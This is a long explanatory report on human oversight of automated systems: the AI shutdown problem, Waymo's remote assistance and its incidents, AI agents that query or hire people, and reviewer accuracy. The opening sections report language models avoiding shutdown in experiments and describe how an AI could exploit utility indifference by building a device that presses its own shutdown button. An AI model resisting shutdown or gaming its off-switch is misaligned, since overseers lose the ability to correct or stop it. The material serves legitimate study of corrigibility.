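The alternative is an AI that complies with a stop command whatever it thinks the command reveals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any systems it builds must be corrigible too. They think uncertainty about goals won't make an AI corrigible. They imagine an AI designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to restrain it by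 saying they are dissatisfied. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

A person with a veto over a corrigible AI would have full authority, because the AI would comply even when it was sure the person was wrong. It is difficult to design an objective that makes an AI behave this way. If the AI scores less for shutting down than for carrying on, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it scores more, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

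*Utility indifference* adjusts the score for shutdown so that the AI expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that the AI then won't sacrifice any score to prevent a press, but it also won't sacrifice any to keep the button working on machines it builds. It can also exploit the adjustment. Suppose the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, and because the adjustment makes a press worth as much as the average outcome without one, a press would also be worth 10. The AI therefore values building the arm at 10, even though the arm shuts it down whenever the coin lands tails.

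More recent designs rank obedience above the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI separate scores for deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. No gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in Garber and colleagues' game, and extends the guarantees to tasks with many steps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for values that no amount of ordinary reward can outweigh. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an AI that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an AI would not need to be uncertain about its goal.

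The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such solutions impose a high "safety tax" by making AI less capable. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he also argues that the case for needing them is incomplete, because an AI's goals might include respect for people's wishes.

In the earlier example, suppose the AI is 99% sure an action is good and the person errs 10% of the time. If the AI's estimate is right, acting is worth 9.7 on average and obeying 8.89, a difference of 0.81. If the true probability is only 50%, acting loses 5 on average and obeying gains 3.5, a difference of 8.5. Obeying is therefore the better policy if the AI is overconfident in this way more than about 9% of the time. The AI can't tell from its own estimate whether it is that overconfident, which is why Carey wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, separate module that engineers can verify.

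Tests give some idea of how far language models obey in practice. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, all released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4), avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 2% of the time.

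Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear commands may explain much of the resistance, and points out that the task involved no serious harm. That is a fair reason not to infer hostile intentions, but an overseer in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

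*The Veto Variable* discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference during training could make it a stable trait, but the paper conjectures that AI systems will by default treat their goals as settled. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that if nobody can guarantee obedience from inside the AI, regulators should require permissions and external controls that work without its cooperation. For example, a bank could refuse any transfer that a person hasn't approved, whatever the AI has concluded about that person's wishes.

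## Driverless cars whose remote staff advise but do not drive

The clearest large-scale example of the sensor role is the remote office that supports a fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of these taxis. When a car's software can't interpret something, the car can send a question to a worker who may be on another continent.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies to describe their remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora, compared the work to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human driver. Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents don't watch a car between requests.

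### One request, step by step

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a request goes like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently go on without help.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of task.
3. The agent looks at the scene and sends back a fact or some advice. The task may be as simple as checking whether a car is clean, or it may involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
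4. The car's software uses the answer or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a pool, and their next request may come from any other car.

The exchange takes seconds on average, and the software stays in control throughout. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The software can also delay acting on advice. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits for a cyclist to cross that route before taking it.

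Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American offices and 250 for the overseas ones. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, not the time the agent needs to look at the scene and respond.

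These agents are clearly sensors under the four questions that classify a role. The car starts the exchange and frames the question, the agent cannot veto the car's plan, and the car does not have to follow the agent's advice. An agent also has no chance to warn of a danger the car hasn't noticed. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind another vehicle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that she had minor injuries. It mentions a remote agent only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb.

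Leaving the driving to software seems to work well on average. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports company figures showing that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The figure doesn't show how much the remote agents' answers contributed, but it is a strong argument against having a person in an office approve every turn.

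### Companies that give their staff more power

Remote staff at other companies can do more than answer questions. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, lets its agents approve a maneuver that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behavior. The software must still check that the maneuver is safe, and can reject, adjust or delay it. If the vehicle can't make such a maneuver without approval, the agent's authority is limited to preventing it.

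Motional's vehicles stop in unusual situations and send an agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Sometimes the agent can also direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely. The company trains its software on plans that agents have reviewed so that it will need less help. In 2022 about 90% of the agents' work concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%.

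Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forward or backward, and as a last resort drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and its software grants them access. Waymo's agents can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 they had never done so outside training.

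| | What remote staff can do | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | Answer questions and suggest paths | Whether to use the answer or path |
| **May Mobility** | Suggest maneuvers, and approve those outside pre-approved behavior | Whether and when to carry them out |
| **Motional** | Approve or replace a plan, and sometimes direct the vehicle to move or stop | Whether it can carry out the instruction safely |
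| **Tesla** | Advise, change the path, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Whether to grant direct control |

Nuro, another of the seven companies, writes that its software will override a remote assistant's input if it could create a safety risk. This reverses the arrangement in most discussions of oversight, where a person overrules the machine.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The software is allowed to reject an answer from remote staff, but this is useful only if it can detect a bad one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which the software did not detect a bad answer.

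At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two left-side stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped first. Three other cars then passed the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

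The agent did not tell the car to go, and had no authority to do so. The car asked for a fact and applied its own rule about when it may pass a bus. Yet it had been waiting correctly until the answer came, so the answer very probably determined what it did next. (The sequence of events isn't quite proof, because Waymo's cars had set off too early at other school buses.)

An invented calculation shows how one word can have this effect. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the bus has active signals and treats agents' answers as 99% reliable. A "No" could be a mistake about a bus with active signals, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or a correct answer about a bus without them, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The "No" should therefore lower the car's estimate from 90% to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, which could lead it to go instead of wait.

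### A bad observation or a bad system

On one reading, the agent simply made a mistake. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus was showing its signals. The question may have made the mistake easier to make because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. An agent who doubted either one could answer "No", and the reply wouldn't show which. The NTSB's account doesn't include what the agent could see or how long they looked. Waymo says that it measures its agents on speed as well as correctness, and that it immediately withdraws the certification of agents who make mistakes until they have retrained.

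*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, takes the other reading, that the system failed because it let a single wrong answer override what its own cameras had detected. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and the report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances.

The assurance is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin the agent supplied a fact, and the car could check it only against the same evidence that had already proved inconclusive. If a car always favored its own assessment over the agent's answer, requesting one would be pointless. A safer design might let a person's answer keep the car stopped, but not let it move the car while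 its cameras still detected a stop arm. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind buses with faulty signals, but that seems a minor drawback near children.

The problem's history also points to the system as a cause. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, covering cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before it had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), Waymo said it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents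 it knew of had happened after the update.

One agent's mistake can't explain that pattern, although wrong answers from agents may have contributed to other incidents. The two readings are compatible, because the agent gave a false answer and Waymo had built a system in which one false answer was enough to cause the incident.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's cars may break the rules around school buses about ten times as often as human drivers do. Koopman calls this a rough calculation. If the estimate is right, cars that are on average much safer than human drivers can still be much worse in a rare situation, as in Meehl's broken leg example. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause yet, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

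### What the case says about overseas staff

Markey's report criticizes Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driver's license but not an American one, and their connection to the cars is slower. The report asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images.

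But that agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence that overseas staff are more dangerous. A normal delay doesn't explain the agent's answer well, because the usual lag from the American offices is about a sixth of a second and the bus stood there long enough for several cars to pass it. A frozen or badly delayed picture could still explain the answer. The concerns about foreign licenses and longer delays may be reasonable, but they need other evidence.

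The report's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Markey asked how often cars request help and how often a person's input changes a car's plan, and every company refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests isn't material because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but it doesn't apply to the second figure, which would count only the input that changed a car's plan.

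Staff numbers don't show how often the cars get advice. If each of Waymo's 70 agents spent 30 seconds on a request and never took a break, they could handle 8,400 requests an hour. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles each hour, so the cars could be getting an answer as often as every three miles, or only once every thousand miles. Motional's figures don't show the frequency either, because the fall from 90% to 6% is a change in the mix of requests, and their total number could have risen or fallen.

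Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and no federal limit on delays. California has started to regulate it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28 that set licensing qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. The department is phasing in some of the rules.

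### When too many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, the cars sent more requests than the agents could keep up with.

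Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to get the cars off the streets.

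Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This number overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But Waymo itself says that agents could not keep up, so the power cut does show that a shortage of staff can cause stops, although nobody has published how many it caused.

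Suppose all 829 cars had requested help at once, and 70 agents had needed 30 seconds for each answer. Only 280 cars would have had a reply within two minutes, and the last would have waited about six. The requests were actually spread out, but the agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

At the dark intersections, some cars did not move until an agent replied. This complicates Waymo's description of its agents as optional helpers and its statement, in its letter to Markey, that a car continues to make its own decisions while it waits for advice. The agents were gates in Baum and Laux's sense, since the process waited for them, but they had no authority over it.

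Waymo calls its system level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, which means that it can handle every driving task within set limits and reach safety without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Aurora says that if remote staff do not answer a truck's request, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

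Smith considered other explanations, including lost wireless contact and cars rejecting all the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports a third possibility Smith raised, that the industry has poor systems for managing requests when there are too many. Because each car sends its own request, an agent may answer one car while another blocks its way.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to ask for help at traffic lights that are out. One message from a person replaces thousands of separate questions. The cars lose a second opinion at each intersection, but the change is probably worthwhile. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the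 power cut.

### Who could stop the cars

During the power cut, the people who most urgently needed to move the cars had no direct way to do it. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. City officials counted more than 60 cars that somebody had to move by hand. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the roads. "They complied," Lurie said, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Lurie had only influence, since San Francisco has no power to regulate Waymo and the company could have refused.

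Waymo refused a request from the Austin school district to stop operating while students were being picked up or dropped off. The district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In November 2025, a federal official asked Waymo whether it had complied with the request or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in early December but would not suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The January 12 incident happened in the morning while a bus was loading students. If the district had been able to enforce its request, the car would probably not have been there, and nobody in Michigan would have had to advise it.

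The NTSB can't order the cars off the road either. It investigates and makes recommendations, which companies and regulators may ignore. In California, however, Waymo needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the department used its authority over that permit in November 2026.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to bar its driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes the incidents that led to the ban. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. Similar incidents in construction zones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Paoletto (2026), in *California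 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume freeway service.

The DMV fits the definition of an overseer because it ordered part of the system's work to stop, and Waymo had to comply whether or not it agreed. Waymo's managers also have authority over the fleet, and they paused driverless freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. The remote agents have neither the DMV's power nor the managers', though they may see more of the cars' difficult moments than anyone else.

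The DMV has strong authority over Waymo, but it acts slowly and can't correct a car that is about to enter a construction zone. Nearly six months passed between the incidents in May and the November order, and Waymo had been gradually resuming freeway rides since late July. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, so the DMV depends partly on the company for evidence. But the DMV could see a pattern across many incidents, which an agent who handles one request and returns to the pool could easily miss.

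Under California's April rules, a city no longer has to rely on a mayor's phone call to clear driverless cars from an area in an emergency. Local emergency officials may declare the area off limits to the cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds.

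## AI agents that question or hire people

Waymo's remote assistants applied for their jobs, and the company trains and pays them to answer questions. An AI agent that can make phone calls can also question people who never agreed to be questioned. Programs normally get what they need from other programs through an *application programming interface* (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Bhatt argues that agents now use people in the same way, and calls the set of requests an agent can make of a person the "Human API". Because an agent has no body, it might ask someone whether a faucet is dripping or a wound is healing. The answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, and the agent then decides what to do next.

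### Who bears the cost of a question

In one of Bhatt's examples, a user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. A call of this kind might go as follows:

1. The agent needs a fact that it can't find online, such as whether a kitchen uses peanut oil.
2. It picks a restaurant and calls.
3. An employee stops work to answer.
4. The agent adds the answer to its comparison and calls the next restaurant.

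The user gets a recommendation and pays little beyond the phone charges. The employee gives up time and attention, the restaurant pays for that time, and customers may have to wait. If each call takes three minutes, 80 calls take four hours of employees' time.

Bhatt also describes risks to privacy and security. An agent with access to its user's messages can work out who knows what and who usually replies, although none of those people agreed to this. The most responsive people then get the most questions. An attacker who takes over the agent can question the same people in the user's name.

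The robots that Rosenthal and colleagues designed consider a person's time before asking for help, but designers of commercial agents don't have to do the same. Suppose a call to a restaurant costs the user 5 cents and the restaurant $1 in wages. An agent that counts only its user's costs will call whenever the answer is worth more than 5 cents to the user, even if it is worth less than the $1.05 the call costs in total.

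People may welcome an agent's questions about their own tasks. Tang and colleagues tested their agent on 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each person did one task in charge of an AI assistant and a similar one with the agent in charge, which asked for their preferences or ideas when it needed them. With the agent in charge, the trip plans were 87% accurate, compared with 73% otherwise, and independent raters preferred the stories. The writers also reported about 20% less mental effort, though the planners' effort did not clearly fall. Some participants felt "carried along". All the participants had volunteered, filled in their own profiles and worked on their own results, so the experiment doesn't show how a restaurant employee feels about the calls.

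### What Bhatt reports and what Bhatt imagines

Bhatt mixes real cases with invented ones. The invented ones include the call to the mother for a Social Security number, the junior doctor sent to check a patient's legs, the nurse whom an agent asks whether a consultant can take another case, and the resident near a bridge who photographs the water level.

The real cases are the restaurant calls, the marketplace RentAHuman, an OpenAI agent that shops but hands control back to the user for payment, and an agent called Henry, which the app developer Alex Finn built with the personal-assistant software OpenClaw. Henry acquired a phone number overnight and called Finn until he answered, to get its next assignment. Finn was giving orders, which is closer to the overseer role than to the sensor role. The shopping agent asks its own user for payment, and RentAHuman's workers signed up, so neither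 case involves bystanders. Bhatt's concern about them therefore rests on one secondhand report about restaurants. The concern is still reasonable because an agent that can call 80 restaurants can also call private individuals.

### How much work RentAHuman has

RentAHuman offers a way to measure how AI agents hire people, at least among people who volunteer for it. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on February 1, 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, Liteplo describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints".

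A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches people's profiles by location and hourly rate. It can then contact someone directly or post a paid task, which the site calls a bounty. The worker does the job and sends proof, usually a photograph. The site holds the payment until the agent accepts the proof.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every task publicly visible on February 20. They got 303 records, while the homepage gave a total of 12,049 bounties. The numbers differ because one task can have places for many workers. A request to follow a social media account might have 500, for example, and the places in the 303 records add up to exactly 12,049. This match suggests that the homepage counted the places in the tasks then on display, although Mehta and Deshkumar think it may have counted all the places ever offered.

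| 2026 | People signed up | Work posted | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | 539,000 | 303 tasks with 12,049 places | 37 tasks marked completed |
| **March** | More than 590,000 | 11,300 "active bounties" | More than 5,500 jobs, according to Tani |
| **May 31** | No figure | 981 listings found, 531 of them already canceled | No figure |
| **December** | More than 787,000 | No total on the homepage | No total on the homepage |

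In February the site had about 45 people for each place but nearly 1,800 for each separate task. The March figure for active bounties may also count places. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 had no place filled. Requesters can close a task themselves, so the label doesn't prove that anybody did the work. Tani's figure of 5,500 jobs is much higher, but it is still less than one job for every 100 people who had signed up.

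Sign-ups have grown slowly since the summer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* cited RentAHuman's own figure of more than 776,000 in July, and the site's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, listed more than 787,000 profiles in early December. The homepage now also addresses human customers, who can choose a worker themselves or let an agent choose.

### Who posts the tasks, and what they ask for

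Of the 303 tasks posted in February, 99 (33%) came through channels meant for software and the other 204 came through the website. Mehta and Deshkumar treat 33% as a minimum for automated posting, because a program that uses the website through a browser looks like a person. The share that AI agents posted on their own initiative could be lower than 33%, since a person can also use a software channel.

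Workers can't rely on the site's labels to know whether a client is a person or software. In February, 300 of the 303 tasks carried the label "human", including all 99 from the software channels.

Requesters marked more than 90% of the February tasks as suitable for remote work, although the marketplace promises to give AI a body. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found more physical work in the listings of May 31. Human coders found that 48.5% of the 779 listings left after removing advertisements and other posts that weren't tasks required action in the physical world. The two figures measure different things, and a job such as photographing a street in any city may count as both remote and physical. Common categories included deliveries, events, marketing campaigns, research fieldwork and writing.

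YeckehZaare mainly studied what workers must supply to show that they have done a job. Of the listings, 58% required written confirmation, 37% photographs, 31% proof of identity, 27% video and 24% use of a personal account. About 19% required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. The advertised price doesn't reflect these requirements, which can make a worker give up more privacy than the task itself does. The study covers only the requirements in listings, so it can't show what workers sent or whether they minded.

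Heavy demands for proof don't seem unique to AI clients. On YeckehZaare's 0-to-5 scale, 58% of the listings labeled as coming from an agent or bot scored 4 or 5, compared with 56% of those labeled human. But the agent-or-bot listings required physical action more often (75% compared with 45%), and 42% of them were research fieldwork, compared with 8% of the human ones. That fits Bhatt's view that agents seek people for what software can't observe. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 72 agent-or-bot listings, posted under 20 names, and the labels are as uncertain as they were in February.

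### Is it a stunt?

Reece Rogers, a reporter at WIRED, tried to find work on the site. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, though he asked for only $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but got no reply. An agent named Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, plus an email. He spent two days on the site and earned nothing. JURIST's writer, a lawyer, registered from Iran and learned in the process that the site's tasks weren't available there.

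Wilkins writes in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a ... Stunt?* that the typical job on RentAHuman is to hold a sign in a public place. Wilkins also describes an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which hired a man in Mexico for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. The agent scolded him for sending photographs when it had asked for video. It relied on him to record the release but couldn't see photographs or video, so its anonymous human operators had to describe what he sent. He later complained that he hadn't received the money, while the operators said they had sent it.

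"Stunt" fairly describes the jobs that made the site famous, but not everything on it. The Debrief reports that an AI engineer found "a few legit things" among a lot of spam, and some of the fieldwork listings may have been real requests for observations. Still, the figures show far more interest in being hired than in hiring, and nobody has yet shown that agents hire people in large numbers for useful work.

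### What Bhatt's proposals would change

Bhatt proposes logs of every question, caps on how many an agent may ask, notice and consent for the people it asks or models, and a right to refuse. Only a binding opt-out and a right to refuse would give those people any authority, and only over their own participation, not over the agent's decisions. The other measures would improve the conditions under which people serve as sensors.

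A log would record whom the agent asked, what it asked and what it did with the answer. Senator Markey could not get this kind of information from the driverless-car companies, but an auditor could get it from a log. A restaurant employee would not benefit from the log directly. The log would also contain private people's answers, so someone would have to decide who may read it.

Caps have the best evidence behind them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave eight language models customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, and limited the number of questions per task. They measured the cost in attention by counting questions and adding a surcharge for those that were hard to read or not worth asking. Scores are out of 100:

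| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Loss in task score | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One question** | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| **Two questions** | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| **Three questions** | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The losses look small partly because the models could do much of the work without asking questions. Just telling them to ask sparingly reduced the calculated burden on users by only 16%. Models also differed in how much their questions helped. On telecom support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When two human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they usually found the one with the higher calculated burden more tiring, mostly because of pointless questions rather than long ones.

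These limits protected the user who assigned the task. Bhatt's fixed hourly cap on each agent's questions would do less for bystanders. At ten calls an hour, the restaurant survey would take eight hours instead of one afternoon, but the agent would still call every restaurant. A restaurant that hears from 50 different agents would need a limit on the calls it receives.

A badly designed cap on an agent's questions could take authority away from people. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an agent that has used up its questions carries on without asking, but they exempted confirmations that the customer-service rules required. Without that exemption, an agent could use up its questions on trivial matters and then make a purchase that its user would have refused.

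Bhatt wants people whom an agent has modeled without their knowledge to be told what it has inferred, and to be able to correct or delete those inferences and opt out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly argue that people affected by an agent need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy, because they never delegated anything to it. Notice alone leaves the agent free to continue. If the agent must comply with an opt-out, the mother in Bhatt's example can stop it from calling her, but only if she hears about it before the first call. The agent may then turn to the next person who usually picks up. Her child has much more power and could forbid the agent to ask anyone else for the number.

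Bhatt also wants paid workers to know when an AI agent is directing them, to have a minimum rate of pay, and to be able to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade privacy. The labels on the February listings show why workers need this disclosure. Refusing protects the worker but rarely stops the task, because the agent can ask someone else from hundreds of thousands of profiles.

Workers may also not realize they have a reason to refuse. JURIST describes a hypothetical agent that tracks someone's movements by splitting the job into small errands. One worker notes when the person leaves a building in the morning, and another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon. Each errand looks harmless, so a right to refuse would help only if the workers knew how the agent would use the information.

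A worker would have authority over the task itself if refusing it on safety grounds required the site to withdraw the listing until someone had checked it. Bhatt doesn't propose this, but does defend "algorithmic resignation", a deliberate decision to rely on human judgment instead of AI assistance. That decision would stop the agent's questions, but it is made by the people who use the agent rather than the people who answer its calls.

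## Whether reviewers who can overrule a system catch its errors

A worker who turns down an AI agent's task usually leaves the agent's plan intact, but a reviewer with authority can change the system's decision. Whether that improves the results depends on which decisions the reviewer overrules. Suppose an insurer's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers, Maya and Tom, each check all 1,000 claims and overrule 50. Maya corrects 40 errors and reverses 10 correct decisions, while Tom corrects 3 errors and reverses 47 correct decisions.

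| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrule rate** | 5% | 5% |
| **Errors corrected** | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| **Good decisions spoiled** | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| **Errors left after review** | 20 | 94 |

Their manager can't tell Maya and Tom apart by counting overrules, but can by comparing their hit rates and false-overrule rates. The *hit rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, which is 80% for Maya and 6% for Tom. The *false-overrule rate* is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer overrules, which is about 1% for Maya and 5% for Tom. Choosing 50 claims at random would find 2.5 errors on average, so Tom is barely doing better than chance.

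### How good a reviewer has to be

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *h* of its wrong decisions and overrules a fraction *f* of its correct ones, then *p* × *h* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more good decisions to spoil. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the hit rate must be more than 4 times the false-overrule rate. At 5% it must be more than 19 times as high, and at 1% more than 99 times. Maya's hit rate is 76 times her false-overrule rate. If the insurer bought better software that made only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, and both her rates stayed the same, she would correct 8 of the errors and spoil about 10 good decisions, leaving about 12 errors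 instead of 10.

This sum counts all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim did five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and the software's errors were all refusals, Maya's 8 corrections would easily outweigh the 10 correct decisions she overturned.

Planting errors to test reviewers measures only the share of errors they catch, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling every decision. An employer also has to check what the reviewer does with decisions known to be right.

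### Teachers who could see that the grade was wrong

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

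| Average distance from the fair grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The 5 was too harsh** | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| **The 5 was too lenient** | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label made teachers' corrections worse when the grade was harsh but made no clear difference when it was lenient. For harsh grades, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without this adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

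The label matters less than how much of the error remained under either label. Although the teachers had what amounted to an answer key, on average they removed only about half of the error when the grade they were shown was too harsh, and less than 40% when it was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues observed that teachers stayed close to the grade they had been shown, whoever had supposedly given it. A reviewer who sees a proposal before forming an opinion may therefore correct it in the right direction but not far enough.

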